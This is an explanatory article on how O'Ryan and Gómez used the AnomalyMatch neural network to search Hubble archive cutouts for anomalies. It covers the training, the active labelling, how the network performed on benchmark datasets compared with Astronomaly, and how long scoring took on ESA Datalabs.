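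The software also keeps a moving average of the weights, which changes more smoothly than the weights do. At each step, the new average is 99% of the old one plus 1% of the current weights. The ImageNet weights that the network starts from would soon stop mattering in a run of a million steps, but they still make up about 37% of the average after a round of only 100. The averaged network would therefore remain fairly close to them in the first round.

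Gómez and O'Ryan also list a "temperature" of 0.5. This setting applies to soft pseudo-labels, which keep the network's probabilities, such as 0.97 for anomaly and 0.03 for nominal, and it pushes those probabilities closer to 0 or 1. By default, the software uses hard pseudo-labels, which assign each image to one class, as in the steps above.

Each step uses a batch of 80 unlabelled images, so a round of 100 steps uses 8,000 of the 10,000 that Gómez and O'Ryan made available for each round of their tests. Adding far more images would not help much in such a short round, because the network would not process most of them. The software's default is now 200 steps.

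O'Ryan and Gómez describe the same method for Hubble, with binary cross-entropy, oversampling and pseudo-labels from high-confidence predictions, but give no threshold, batch size, learning rate or number of steps. Since they used an early version of AnomalyMatch, these values may have differed from those in the table. They report that the final training used the 1,400 labelled images and about 99,000 unlabelled ones, roughly a thousandth of the archive, and took less than four hours on a graphics processor. If each step used 80 unlabelled images, training would have needed about 1,240 steps to use each of the 99,000 once, over 12 times as many steps as in a test round.

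## How did three labelled disks grow into a training set of 1,400 images?

O'Ryan and Gómez started with 131 labelled images. Three showed edge-on protoplanetary disks and came from O'Ryan's earlier search for interacting galaxies. The other 128 were nominal images of individual galaxies, star fields and image defects, which the two researchers picked out by looking through randomly selected cutouts.

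Three examples can't cover the variety among edge-on protoplanetary disks. *The Anatomy of an Unusual Edge-on Protoplanetary Disk I* (2021) and *The edge-on protoplanetary disk HH 48 NE I* (2023) describe two disks that the same Hubble programme observed through the F814W filter. Both show the typical dark lane between two bright patches, but other features are less consistent. The jet of HH 48 NE shows up in visible light but not clearly in F814W. The disk in the 2021 paper, Oph163131, looks about 4.5 times as long as it is thick, while for most others the ratio is below three.

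### One round of labelling

Labelling takes place in a panel of buttons and sliders that opens in a web browser. Gómez and O'Ryan describe a round of active learning in the current version, which may differ in detail from the early one that they used for Hubble:

1. The astronomer sets the number of training steps and the number of unlabelled images to load, then presses "Train".
2. When training ends, the software scores this pool of unlabelled images and displays the one with the highest score.
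3. The astronomer examines the image, adjusting the brightness or contrast if necessary, and presses "Anomalous" or "Nominal". Either button adds the image to the training set with that label.
4. The astronomer continues down the ranking for as long as they like.
5. The astronomer presses "Train" again, and the network trains on the enlarged set.

A "Remember" button saves an image's name to a file for later inspection. The software also saves the labels and the network between sessions, and a user can remove a label, according to Gómez and O'Ryan's instructions. When satisfied with the results, the astronomer clicks "Evaluate Search Dir" to score the full collection of images.

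AnomalyMatch shows the images with the highest scores first, although the user can start from the lowest scores or the middle of the ranking. Astrobites' *1,339 of These Are Not Like the Others*, a summary for students, instead describes the program as choosing the images it could learn the most from. Some other tools do work partly in this way, such as Protege, which mixes in objects whose interest to the user it can't yet predict well.

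Labelling the highest-scoring images first is efficient, because every label either confirms a find or corrects a false alarm, but users don't see anomalies with low scores. Gómez and O'Ryan advise users to also consider what the network is getting wrong. The software can hold back some of the labelled images as a test set and display those that the network misjudged most badly. Doing this at the start of the Hubble search would have hurt training, because holding back a single disk would have removed a third of the labelled anomalies.

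O'Ryan and Gómez do not say how many rounds they ran or how many images they viewed. They probably loaded a great many, since a random pool of 100,000 cutouts would contain only about five of the 5,000 that eventually ranked highest. To collect 372 more anomalies as distinctive as those, they would have needed several million cutouts, or fewer if they accepted less striking objects. Either way, the ranking meant they did not have to look at most of the pool.

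### Pushing image defects down the ranking

A network that has seen few nominal examples can give high scores to images that are merely faulty. Gómez and O'Ryan mention bad detector chips, out-of-focus regions and false detections. Suppose that 30 of the 100 highest-ranked images show the same kind of bright streak. The astronomer marks one or two of them as nominal and trains the network again. Streaks then get lower scores, and nominal pseudo-labels lower those scores further, so the astronomer doesn't have to label the rest.

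O'Ryan and Gómez added 897 nominal images in this way, choosing uninteresting shapes and defects that had scored highly. These were largely images that the network had got wrong, unlike the original 128, which were chosen at random. Correcting a mistake is usually more useful for training than adding another random star field, which the network probably scores near zero already.

### Why the target changed

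During the labelling rounds, the network also gave high scores to mergers, lenses, jellyfish galaxies and other oddly shaped objects. O'Ryan and Gómez attribute this to the odd shape of the disks. The small number of labels probably contributed. Two bright patches side by side could be the two halves of a disk or the cores of two merging galaxies, and three examples give the network little help in telling them apart. The first nominal images showed individual galaxies, star fields and defects, so the training did not directly penalise a high score for a merger.

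The researchers marked the mergers and lenses as anomalies because they wanted to find more of them. Marking them as nominal would have narrowed the search to disks again. The change also suited the data, because these objects were more likely than edge-on disks to appear in the cutouts. Edge-on disks are rare among ACS images taken through F814W, since astronomers often observe them at other wavelengths or with the older Wide Field Planetary Camera 2, and some are very hard for Hubble to resolve.

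O'Ryan and Gómez acknowledge that they had not envisioned using the program this way. They intended for an astronomer to look for one type of object and mark any unwanted anomalies as nominal. A later search, described in *High-Redshift Gravitational Lens Discoveries in JWST NIRCam using AnomalyMatch* (Dima, O'Ryan and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to this. It started with 11 gravitational lenses in James Webb Space Telescope images and kept lenses as its only target.

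The Hubble training set changed as follows:

| Labelled images | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Mergers | 0 | 178 |
| Gravitational lenses | 0 | 63 |
| Other anomalies, including disks | 3 | 134 |
| All anomalies | 3 | 375 |
| Nominal images | 128 | 1,025 |
| Total | 131 | 1,400 |

O'Ryan and Gómez made sure that shredding had not put several cutouts of the same object into this set. The final training run, which also used about 99,000 unlabelled images, took under four hours on a graphics processor. They call this a hybrid approach, in which active learning collects enough anomalies before a semi-supervised training run with no further labelling.

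### No new disks

The search found no previously unknown edge-on protoplanetary disks. O'Ryan and Gómez list two among their finds and mark both as already in the literature. But NASA's press release listed such disks among the "additional discoveries", and ESA/Hubble's also included them among the objects the team had discovered.

O'Ryan and Gómez attribute the lack of new disks to having already added the known ones to the training set as it grew, and to the small number of F814W observations of such disks. They add that these disks rarely appear by chance in the background of other observations.

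The change of target may also have made disks harder to find. At the start, every labelled anomaly was a disk. If the final set contained all nine disks from O'Ryan's earlier search, they would have made up only 2.4% of the labelled anomalies. In a batch with eight labelled anomalies, all eight would at first have been copies of the labelled disks, but by the end only about one batch in five would have included a disk. The network may still have recognised disks well, but O'Ryan and Gómez do not report how it ranked the known disks before and after the change, so the result is weak evidence about how many undiscovered disks the archive contains.

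### Did the network find types it had never been shown?

Lensed quasars are the best-documented case. O'Ryan and Gómez report that the initial training set contained none, but the network gave lensed quasars high scores even in the first rounds. They then added one to the training set and found four more.

According to the journal paper, the network had one labelled example of a lensed quasar before the last four were found. The paper's table lists five lensed quasars, so it appears to count the one that they added to the training set. In their shorter account in CERN Courier, however, they write that the network recovered five lensed quasars "without any lensed quasars in its training set", and they treat this as proof that it can generalise beyond the types it was taught. Astrobites also reports that the training set contained none.

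The two accounts also disagree about the timing. According to CERN Courier, the network could flag unfamiliar types once the training set had grown to 1,400 images, but according to the journal paper, it could do so in the first rounds. The journal paper is the better source because it describes the order of events, while the magazine article only summarises them. The paper supports the claim that at least one lensed quasar ranked highly before the network had a labelled example of one, but it is unclear whether some of the other four did too.

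O'Ryan and Gómez explain the result by shared visual features. A lensed quasar can have arcs, as a gravitational lens does, or several bright spots close together, as a merger does. A network that has learned to score those features highly could pick out a lensed quasar without an example of one. The explanation is plausible, but it only works if they had already labelled some lenses or mergers. In the first round, the only labelled anomalies were disks, so it can't explain a high score in that round. O'Ryan and Gómez don't specify which anomalies they had labelled when the first lensed quasar appeared.

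O'Ryan and Gómez made their claim more cautious between the preprint and the published paper. In the preprint, they wrote that AnomalyMatch "excelled" at detecting anomalies for which they had provided no examples. In the published version, they say that it successfully detected several such types, add the explanation about shared features, and concede that the network would probably miss anomalies with fundamentally different shapes.

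Five objects are also a small sample, and astronomers already knew about all of them. Nobody has counted the lensed quasars among the 99.6 million cutouts, so we cannot tell from these five what share the network detected. A stronger test would be to remove every example of one type from the training set, retrain the network, and check how many known objects of that type still rank near the top. O'Ryan and Gómez do not report such a test.

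Gómez and O'Ryan write in the method paper that a search beginning with three disks ended with 17 categories of anomaly. This is true of the whole process, including the astronomers' part in it. But the network that produced the final ranking had trained on 375 labelled anomalies, nearly two-thirds of them mergers or lenses. Much of the variety in the results came from people recognising unfamiliar objects near the top of the ranking and keeping them.

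### What "anomaly" came to mean

By the end of the labelling, a high score meant that an image resembled the objects O'Ryan and Gómez had chosen to mark as anomalies. Their treatment of mergers had the largest effect. Mergers made up 47% of the labelled anomalies and a similar share of the distinct objects in the final list. The labels probably account for part of this similarity, but mergers are also the most common of these anomalies and among the easiest to recognise, so they would tend to be numerous in both groups.

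The decision also affected the rarer types, because people inspected only the 5,000 highest-ranked cutouts and each merger among them took a place that another object could have had. Marking mergers as nominal would have produced a different list from the same archive. O'Ryan and Gómez say they would remove mergers this way in future searches for a particular type of anomaly.

Gómez and O'Ryan labelled the images in these rounds by shape alone, without looking up each object in the literature. They could therefore have labelled a spiral galaxy as a lens if one of its arms looked like a lensed arc, and training on that image would have raised the scores of similar spirals. They expect such mistakes in real searches, especially with ambiguous images, but have not measured how much harm the mistakes do.

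Other programs also depend on the user's labels. Sreejith and Nichol (2026), in *Comparing Active Anomaly Detection Frameworks*, tested Astronomaly, Protege and PineForest, which also adjust their rankings to an astronomer's feedback. The effect of earlier labels depended on which objects had been labelled, and it differed between tools. Sreejith and Nichol left out AnomalyMatch because it learns its own features from the images, while the other three use measurements prepared in advance, so the size of the effect may be different for AnomalyMatch.

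Astronomaly and Protege also let the user grade each object from 0 to 5, according to Sreejith and Nichol. An astronomer could give an ordinary merger a 2 and an Einstein cross a 5, and the tool would learn to rank the cross higher. AnomalyMatch offers only two labels, "Anomalous" and "Nominal". Once O'Ryan and Gómez had decided to count mergers as anomalies, they could not record that a lensed quasar interested them more.

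## How well did AnomalyMatch do on test datasets?

Nobody knows how many anomalies the Hubble archive contains, so nobody can calculate what share AnomalyMatch found. Gómez and O'Ryan instead measured its performance on three collections in which every image already had a label. They gave the network a few of the labels, had it rank the remaining images, and compared the ranking with the withheld labels.

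The first preprint covered two test datasets, one of everyday photographs and one of common galaxy types. The version accepted in June 2026 adds a third, of galaxies that Galaxy Zoo volunteers judged for oddness. AnomalyMatch did much worse on this third dataset, which is the most similar to the Hubble search.

### Measuring a ranking

Suppose that an astronomer inspects every image with a score above some threshold. The anomalies above it are true positives (TP) and the nominal images above it are false positives (FP), or false alarms. Below the threshold, the anomalies are false negatives (FN) and the nominal images are true negatives (TN). Three ratios follow from these counts:

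$$\text{Precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP} \qquad \text{Recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN} \qquad \text{FPR} = \frac{FP}{FP + TN}$$

Precision is the share of inspected images that are anomalies, and recall is the share of all anomalies that the astronomer sees. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of all nominal images that score above the threshold.

Gómez and O'Ryan also define an "anomaly detection efficiency", which is the recall for a list of fixed length:

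$$\text{Efficiency at } p\% = \frac{\text{anomalies in the top } p\% \text{ of scores}}{\text{all anomalies}} \times 100\%$$

This number can be low even for a perfect ranking. If a quarter of all images are anomalies, the top 1% of images can hold at most 4% of the anomalies.

Two other measures cover all thresholds at once. AUROC is the area under the curve of recall plotted against the false positive rate, and AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision plotted against recall:

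$$\text{AUROC} = \int_0^1 \text{Recall}\; d(\text{FPR}) \qquad \text{AUPRC} = \int_0^1 \text{Precision}\; d(\text{Recall})$$

AUROC and AUPRC both equal 1 for a perfect ranking. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, rewrite both as averages over the anomalies, which makes them easier to interpret. AUROC is the average share of nominal images that rank below an anomaly. AUPRC is the average precision at an anomaly's position in the list.

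For example, take 1,000 images of which ten are anomalies, ranked in two different ways:

| | Ranking A | Ranking B |
|---|---|---|
| Order | 50 nominal images, all ten anomalies, then the rest | Nine anomalies, 500 nominal images, the tenth anomaly, then the rest |
| AUROC | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| AUPRC | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Anomalies in the first ten images | 0 | 9 |

AUROC gives equal weight to every case of a nominal image ranking above an anomaly, wherever it occurs in the list, so 50 nominal images above all ten anomalies lower the score as much as 500 above a single one. AUPRC penalises false alarms near the top more heavily. An astronomer with time to inspect only ten images would much prefer ranking B.

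The two measures also have different baselines. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) explain in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* that a random ranking has an AUROC of 0.5 on any dataset, whereas its AUPRC equals the share of anomalies. So an AUPRC of 0.5 is impressive if 1% of the images are anomalies but mediocre if 25% are.

Researchers disagree about which measure to use when one class is rare. Saito and Rehmsmeier recommend precision and recall, because people often take a low false positive rate to mean that most selected items are correct. Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, defend the curve from which AUROC is calculated. McDermott and colleagues show that rarity alone is not a reason to prefer AUPRC. They recommend AUROC when missing a case is harmful, as in cancer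 screening, and AUPRC when only the top candidates go on to expensive checks. In the Hubble search, people examined only the 5,000 highest-scoring cutouts, so precision near the top of the ranking matters most.

### Simulated labelling

No astronomer reviewed images during the tests. Gómez and O'Ryan trained the network in three cycles of 100 training steps. After a cycle, they added the ten highest-scoring anomalies and the ten highest-scoring nominal images to the training set, with their correct labels. The nominal images stood in for the false alarms an astronomer would correct.

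No training followed the third cycle, so only the first two of these additions could affect the final ranking. This is consistent with the Galaxy Zoo totals, where the largest run went from 400 labels to 440.

Labelling images would be harder for a real astronomer. The simulation always finds ten anomalies, however far down the list they are, while an astronomer would have to look through all the nominal images above them. The simulated labels also contain no mistakes beyond those already in the collection. Gómez and O'Ryan acknowledge both simplifications and expect lower accuracy in practice.

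### Everyday photographs and common galaxies

The first dataset, miniImageNet, contains colour photographs in 100 classes. Gómez and O'Ryan chose five classes and treated each in turn as the anomaly and everything else as nominal, so anomalies made up about 1% of the images. Each run began with five labelled anomalies and 495 labelled nominal images, and 625 anomalies were left to find at the end.

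The second collection, GalaxyMNIST, has four galaxy types in equal numbers, so whichever type served as the anomaly made up 25% of the images. These runs started with 10 labelled anomalies and 30 nominal images.

| Collection | Anomaly | AUROC | AUPRC | Anomalies in top 100 | Anomalies in top 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| miniImageNet | Guitar | 0.95 | 0.75 | 100 | 474 |
| miniImageNet | Hourglass | 0.97 | 0.84 | 100 | 531 |
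| miniImageNet | Printer | 0.97 | 0.85 | 100 | 537 |
| miniImageNet | Piano | 0.97 | 0.83 | 100 | 527 |
| miniImageNet | Orange | 0.95 | 0.82 | 100 | 517 |
| miniImageNet | Mean | 0.96 | 0.82 | 100 | 517 |
| GalaxyMNIST | Smooth, round | 0.98 | 0.95 | 100 | 998 |
| GalaxyMNIST | Smooth, cigar-shaped | 0.74 | 0.51 | 79 | 643 |
| GalaxyMNIST | Edge-on disk | 0.89 | 0.74 | 97 | 851 |
| GalaxyMNIST | Unbarred spiral | 0.94 | 0.89 | 100 | 988 |
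| GalaxyMNIST | Mean | 0.89 | 0.77 | 94 | 870 |

On miniImageNet, the 100 images AnomalyMatch ranked highest were all correct for each of the five kinds of anomaly, and the top 1,000 contained 83% of the anomalies on average. A random selection of 1,000 images would have contained about ten anomalies.

However, miniImageNet is a subset of ImageNet, which supplied the network's starting weights. The network had therefore already learned to recognise guitars and pianos, probably from some of the same photographs. Gómez and O'Ryan concede that this may have inflated the results. They suggest repeating the test with random starting weights, or with weights trained on relevant images. As it stands, the test is weak evidence of how well the network finds shapes that ImageNet does not contain, such as lensed arcs.

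GalaxyMNIST avoids most of this problem but is easier in another way, because a random selection of 100 images would include about 25 anomalies. Gómez and O'Ryan describe it as a test of classification more than of anomaly detection. AnomalyMatch did worst on cigar-shaped galaxies, with an AUPRC only twice the random value. These galaxies and disks seen from the side are both long and thin, and people also struggle to tell them apart in these images.

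The paper states that three of the four galaxy types had perfect precision in the top 0.1% of scores, but its table shows this only for the round galaxies and the spirals. The difference is small in practice, because the other two types each had one false alarm among about nine images. The statement is left over from the first preprint, where three types did have perfect precision.

### Galaxies that volunteers called odd

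For the third test, Gómez and O'Ryan used 61,578 galaxies from Galaxy Zoo 2. A galaxy counted as an anomaly if more than 90% of the volunteers called it odd, which gives 924 anomalies, or 1.5% of the collection. These include mergers, rings, overlapping galaxies and some faulty images, so they vary far more than a set of guitars does.

Gómez and O'Ryan tried three starting sets and repeated each with nine seeds. A seed is a number that fixes the random choices in a run, such as which images start with labels. The averages were:

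| Starting labels | AUROC | AUPRC | Precision in top 0.1% | Precision in top 1% | Anomalies in top 100 | Anomalies in top 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 anomalies, 100 normal | 0.87 | 0.12 | 33% | 20% | 30 | 171 |
| 200 anomalies, 200 normal | 0.91 | 0.17 | 40% | 25% | 39 | 210 |
| 6 anomalies, 394 normal | 0.71 | 0.06 | 24% | 12% | 22 | 105 |

With 200 labelled anomalies, the AUROC of 0.91 is not far below the miniImageNet average of 0.96, but the AUPRC is only 0.17 compared with 0.82. Anomalies make up a similar share of both collections, so their rarity explains little of the gap in AUPRC.

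Both numbers can be right because normal galaxies far outnumber anomalies. The final training set used 220 of the 924 anomalies, leaving 704 to find among about 61,100 unlabelled galaxies. An AUROC of 0.91 means that, on average, 9% of the 60,400 normal galaxies, or about 5,400, rank above an anomaly. The first 1,000 galaxies in the ranking contain 210 anomalies and 790 false alarms, which gives a recall of 30% and a false positive rate of 1.3%. This looks good on the ROC curve, but nearly four in five of the galaxies an astronomer would see are false alarms.

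A random selection of 1,000 images would contain about 12 anomalies, so AnomalyMatch still found 18 times as many. Its ranking would save an astronomer a lot of time, but the list would include false positives.

The run that started with six anomalies, which Gómez and O'Ryan consider the most realistic starting set, did worst. Its precision was 24% in the top 0.1% and 12% in the top 1%, so about seven in every eight galaxies in the top 1% were false alarms. Gómez and O'Ryan give 32% and 19% in their text, but those figures are the averages of all three settings.

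### The comparison with Astronomaly

Gómez and O'Ryan chose the 90% threshold to match an earlier test of Astronomaly, the program that lets users grade objects from 0 to 5. Lochner and Bassett (2020), in *Astronomaly*, describe how it ranked the same galaxies:

1. The software traces the outline of the galaxy at six brightness levels and fits an ellipse to each outline. In an ordinary galaxy the ellipses fit well and line up, while in a merger they tend to fit badly and point in different directions. The software turns this into 21 numbers, called features.
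2. An algorithm called an isolation forest splits the galaxies into groups at random values of randomly chosen features until each galaxy is alone. Unusual galaxies need fewer splits, so they get higher raw scores.
3. The user grades some of the highest-ranked galaxies by how interesting they are.
4. A second model learns from these grades and predicts a grade for every other galaxy.
5. The software combines the raw score with the predicted grade and ranks the galaxies again.

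The formula for the last step is

$$\hat{S} = S \tanh\big(\delta - 1 + \operatorname{arctanh}(\tilde{U})\big), \qquad \tilde{U} = 0.1 + 0.85\,\frac{U}{5}, \qquad \delta = e^{d/d_0}$$

where *S* is the raw score, *U* is the grade, *d* is the distance (measured in features) to the nearest galaxy that the user has graded, and *d₀* is the average of such distances. For a graded galaxy, *d* is zero and the formula reduces to *S* times *Ũ*. A galaxy with a grade of 5 keeps 95% of its raw score, and one with a grade of 0 keeps only 10%. At the average distance, though, even a galaxy with a predicted grade of 0 keeps about 95%. The grades therefore mostly affect close lookalikes, and unfamiliar objects stay near their original place in the ranking, where the user has a chance to see them. AnomalyMatch has no equivalent safeguard, since a confident nominal pseudo-label pushes an unfamiliar object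 further down.

Astronomaly also doesn't need a powerful computer. Lochner and Bassett extracted the features from all 61,578 galaxies in 56 minutes on a laptop, and updating the ranking with 200 grades took about four seconds. But the user can only find anomalies that show up in the features. The ellipses don't record colour, for instance, so a galaxy with an ordinary shape and a strange colour would not stand out.

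Gómez and O'Ryan compared AnomalyMatch with Astronomaly by plotting the share of anomalies found at each point in each method's ranking. They used their AnomalyMatch runs with 200 labelled anomalies and the published curve for Astronomaly. Astronomaly had found a larger share near the top of the list, but AnomalyMatch was ahead further down. They call the overall performance comparable.

The two programs started with different information. For Astronomaly, Lochner and Bassett used volunteers' votes to grade the 200 galaxies with the highest raw scores, whether or not they were anomalies, so they did not need to know any anomalies in advance. AnomalyMatch started with 200 confirmed anomalies and ended with 440 labels in all, more than twice as many as Astronomaly had. When AnomalyMatch started with only six anomalies, it found half as many in the top 1,000, so a comparison on equal terms would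 probably have favoured Astronomaly. However, graded votes carry more information per image than a choice between two labels.

One dataset also wouldn't be enough to show which program is better. Sreejith and Nichol gave Astronomaly, Protege and PineForest the same features and counted the objects of interest among the first 100 that each program presented. Protege did best on measurements of changing brightness, finding 83 variable stars, compared with 78 for PineForest and 38 for Astronomaly. On galaxy images from the Euclid space telescope, PineForest found 70 disturbed galaxies, Astronomaly found 29 and Protege found 19.

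The comparison also used Astronomaly's original ellipse features. A later search for gravitational lenses, described in *The promise of self-supervised and active learning for Strong Lens discovery* (2026), used Protege with features that a neural network had learned from unlabelled images.

### What the 90% threshold does to the results

This test treats a galaxy as normal even if 85% of volunteers called it odd, so if AnomalyMatch ranks that galaxy near the top, the result counts as a false alarm. Lochner and Bassett called the threshold pessimistic for this reason, and expected an expert to accept many galaxies below it as anomalies.

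Gómez and O'Ryan tried other thresholds and counted the anomalies among the 2,000 highest-scoring galaxies:

| Votes needed | Anomalies to find | Found in top 2,000 | Share of anomalies found | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 289 | 154 | 53% | 8% |
| 80% | 2,050 | 662 | 32% | 33% |
| 70% | 3,651 | 928 | 25% | 46% |

Gómez and O'Ryan emphasise that AnomalyMatch finds a smaller share of the anomalies as the threshold gets looser. This is partly because a list with 2,000 places cannot include all 3,651 anomalies. Precision rises as the threshold loosens, and is nearly six times higher at 70% than at 95%. The list would therefore look better to an astronomer with broader interests than the results at the 90% threshold alone suggest.

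The threshold probably affected training as well. In each cycle, the simulation labelled the ten highest-scoring false alarms as normal. Some of these must have been galaxies just short of the 90% threshold, which an astronomer labelling by eye could have marked as anomalies. Training on them as normal would have lowered the scores of other odd galaxies.

Gómez and O'Ryan looked at the clearest disagreements in one run, 82 galaxies that AnomalyMatch scored above 0.95 although they had less than 90% of the votes. Many do look odd, including overlapping galaxies and a polar ring galaxy, which has a ring at a steep angle to its disk. These 82 can account for only part of the false alarms.

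AnomalyMatch also scored 112 galaxies below 0.2 even though they had passed the vote. Many were ring galaxies, which Gómez and O'Ryan think were missing from the training images. Galaxies with two cores often scored low too, and Lochner and Bassett had found that Astronomaly missed galaxies with several cores. Some of the other low-scoring images had colour errors or defects. Volunteers had reason to call these odd, but an astronomer searching for unusual objects would want them ranked near the bottom.

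### The number of labels and the length of training

Gómez and O'Ryan used the guitar photographs to test how many labelled examples AnomalyMatch needs:

| Starting labels | Labels added per cycle | AUROC | AUPRC | Precision in top 0.1% | Anomalies in top 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 anomaly, 99 normal | 10 | 0.92 | 0.35 | 59% | 359 |
| 5 anomalies, 495 normal | 20 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 100% | 483 |
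| 10 anomalies, 990 normal | 40 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 100% | 476 |

The run that started with one guitar image had a precision of 59% in the top 0.1%, and its AUPRC was less than half that of the other runs. AUROC differs much less, at 0.92 and 0.95 for the first two rows of the table. The AnomalyMatch paper still states that precision in the top 0.1% was perfect in every case, and concludes that a shortage of labels is not a major limitation. This run did have a perfect result in the first preprint, and the claim stayed in the text after the numbers changed.

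The table supports the narrower conclusion that going from five labelled anomalies to ten makes little difference for guitars. The starting labels and the labels added later increase together, so the table can't show their separate effects. The conclusion also doesn't extend to varied anomalies. In the Galaxy Zoo test, doubling both the labelled anomalies, from 100 to 200, and the normal images raised the number of anomalies found in the top 1,000 from 171 to 210.

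In a second experiment with guitars, Gómez and O'Ryan changed the length of each training cycle:

| Iterations per cycle | AUROC | AUPRC | Precision in top 1% | Anomalies in top 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 75% | 522 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 70% | 486 |
| 250 | 0.92 | 0.73 | 68% | 459 |
| 500 | 0.93 | 0.73 | 68% | 461 |

The paper recommends about 100 iterations per cycle, but 50 gave the best result on every measure in the table. That was also the shortest setting tested, so the best length could be even shorter. The results still support the broader point that long cycles do worse.

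These differences are between single runs, so some could be chance. The guitar test with five starting anomalies and 100 iterations appears in three of their tables, with 474, 483 and 486 anomalies in the top 1,000. A gap of about a dozen could therefore be chance, but the 522 for the shortest cycles is well outside that range.

The first preprint also included a test of active learning itself, which the accepted version omits. For guitars, the AUPRC was 0.70 with the starting labels alone, 0.79 with labels added between cycles, and 0.85 when the network had the same total number of labels from the start. This supports the hybrid approach O'Ryan and Gómez took with Hubble, in which they finished with a training run on all the collected labels.

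### How far the results carry over to Hubble

Gómez and O'Ryan call Galaxy Zoo the closest of the three datasets to a real search for anomalies, although they say much the same of miniImageNet because anomalies make up 1% of it. Galaxy Zoo is the better guide to such a search because its images show galaxies, its anomalies are varied, and people disagreed about which galaxies were odd.

Even so, anomalies are probably much rarer in the Hubble cutouts, and precision depends heavily on rarity. If *r* is recall, *f* is the false positive rate and π is the share of anomalies, then

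$$\text{Precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

The top 1,000 images in the Galaxy Zoo test had a recall of 30% and a false positive rate of 1.3%, which gave a precision of 21%. If one image in 10,000 were an anomaly, the same rates would give a precision of about 0.2%. Raising that precision to 50% would require a false positive rate of around 0.003%, or about two false alarms among the 60,400 normal galaxies in the test. The test is too small to measure a rate that low reliably.

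The Hubble search also used a much smaller part of its ranking than the tests did. People inspected 5,000 cutouts, the top 0.005% of 99.6 million. The same fraction of the Galaxy Zoo test set would be three galaxies. Gómez and O'Ryan report precision only for fractions of 0.1% or more, and 0.1% of the Hubble cutouts would be nearly 100,000.

The Hubble search should have been easier than the tests in some ways. Many of its cutouts show star fields or defects, which are simpler to reject than an ordinary spiral, and the final training set had 375 labelled anomalies, more than any test run had. But the images themselves were probably harder to work with. Lochner and Bassett describe the Galaxy Zoo images as clear views of well-resolved galaxies, while many Hubble cutouts show small, faint objects in a single filter.

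Gómez and O'Ryan ran these tests with version 1.1.0 of AnomalyMatch, so the early version used for Hubble may have behaved differently too. They also caution that they have barely studied how results vary with the seed and the training settings. The tests make it plausible that AnomalyMatch would put many anomalies near the top of the Hubble ranking, but only O'Ryan and Gómez's inspection of the top 5,000 cutouts gives direct evidence of how many false alarms came with them.

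## How were 99.6 million images scored in two and a half days?

After the final training run, O'Ryan and Gómez used the network, with its weights fixed, to score every cutout. The program read the HDF5 files in batches of 100,000 images, about one file at a time, and ran for 2.5 days without human input. It produced a plain-text table with one row per cutout, listing its Hubble Source Catalogue source ID and anomaly score. The table had no coordinates or object types, so the researchers had to find those afterwards for the objects they examined.

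Scoring an image takes much less work than training on it, because each cutout goes through the network only once, with no altered copies and no weights to adjust. The average rate was

$$\frac{99.6\ \text{million images}}{2.5 \times 86{,}400\ \text{seconds}} \approx 461\ \text{images per second}$$

At 99.6 million images in two and a half days, a file of 100,000 images took about 217 seconds to score. The final training run, which used roughly as many images as one file holds, took up to four hours. The abstract of the Hubble paper gives the scoring time as 2–3 days, which would mean about 380 to 580 images per second.

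A person viewing one image a second would need just over three years to see all 99.6 million without stopping, or 15 years working eight hours a day, 230 days a year.

### Bringing the code to the data

The program ran on ESA Datalabs, the platform that let O'Ryan and colleagues make the cutouts without downloading Hubble's mosaics. López-Caniego, Kruk and colleagues write in *ESA Datalabs* that astronomers use the platform through a web browser, and that its computers are in the same data centre near Madrid as ESA's science archives.

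At 100 megabits per second, an astronomer would need three months to download the whole Hubble archive of about 100 terabytes, but about two days to download the cutouts, which total no more than 2.2 terabytes. Because it avoids these downloads, Datalabs was more important for making the cutouts, which required access to thousands of large mosaics, than for scoring them. Another computer with a suitable graphics processor could have done the scoring.

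O'Ryan and Gómez write in CERN Courier that the run used a single graphics processor, a chip that performs many simple calculations at once. They do not say which model of processor it was. In December 2025, each Datalabs computer had two NVIDIA L4 graphics processors, 128 ordinary processors and 1,250 gigabytes of memory, according to de Bruijne's presentation *ESA Datalabs* (2025). The Hubble search finished by May 2025, so it may have used different hardware. De Bruijne also states that Datalabs is not a high-performance computing system.

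O'Ryan and Gómez call Datalabs an "ideal platform" for exploring large datasets, though Gómez is not a neutral judge, since he co-authored the presentation by López-Caniego and colleagues. Still, the run shows that a small network can score an archive of this size without a supercomputer.

### Why loading the images took longest

O'Ryan and Gómez report that the main bottleneck was loading the images into memory. Before the network can score a cutout, the program must read it from storage, convert it into a grid of brightness values and pass it to the graphics processor. Scoring is quick because EfficientNetLite0 needs well under a billion arithmetic operations for an image of 150 by 150 pixels, and a modern graphics processor can perform trillions per second. The search averaged about 461 images per second, which the processor could have scored in a small fraction of a second, so it was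 probably idle for much of the 2.5 days.

The delay probably came from processing the images one by one, or from the storage system, which Datalabs computers reach over a network. O'Ryan and Gómez do not break down the loading time, but the amount of data is too small to explain the delay. Even uncompressed, 461 cutouts come to about 10 megabytes, and an ordinary hard drive can read more than 100 megabytes per second.

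Packing the cutouts into about 1,000 files must have saved time. If each cutout had been in its own file, and each file had taken a hundredth of a second to open, opening the files alone would have taken more than 11 days.

A faster graphics processor would have made little difference to the total time, but loading several files at once could have shortened it considerably. Each cutout is scored independently, so the work is easy to divide. Ten copies of the program, each processing a tenth of the files, could have finished in about six hours if the storage had delivered files fast enough for all of them.

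### What the 2.5 days leave out

Scoring the cutouts took two and a half days, and nobody had examined the 5,000 top-scoring ones by then. NASA's announcement mistakenly gave two and a half days as the time the team took to identify more than 1,300 objects.

The 2.5 days don't include making the cutouts, which already existed from the earlier search for interacting galaxies, a project that took three months in all. *Cutana* (Gómez, Ruhberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that standard software made 303 cutouts per second from Euclid telescope images. At that rate, making 99.6 million would take almost four days. The 2.5 days also exclude the labelling rounds and the final training.

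An astronomer could reuse the cutout files to search for a different type of object, but would still need to label images, train the network, run the scoring again and review the results.

### What the score means

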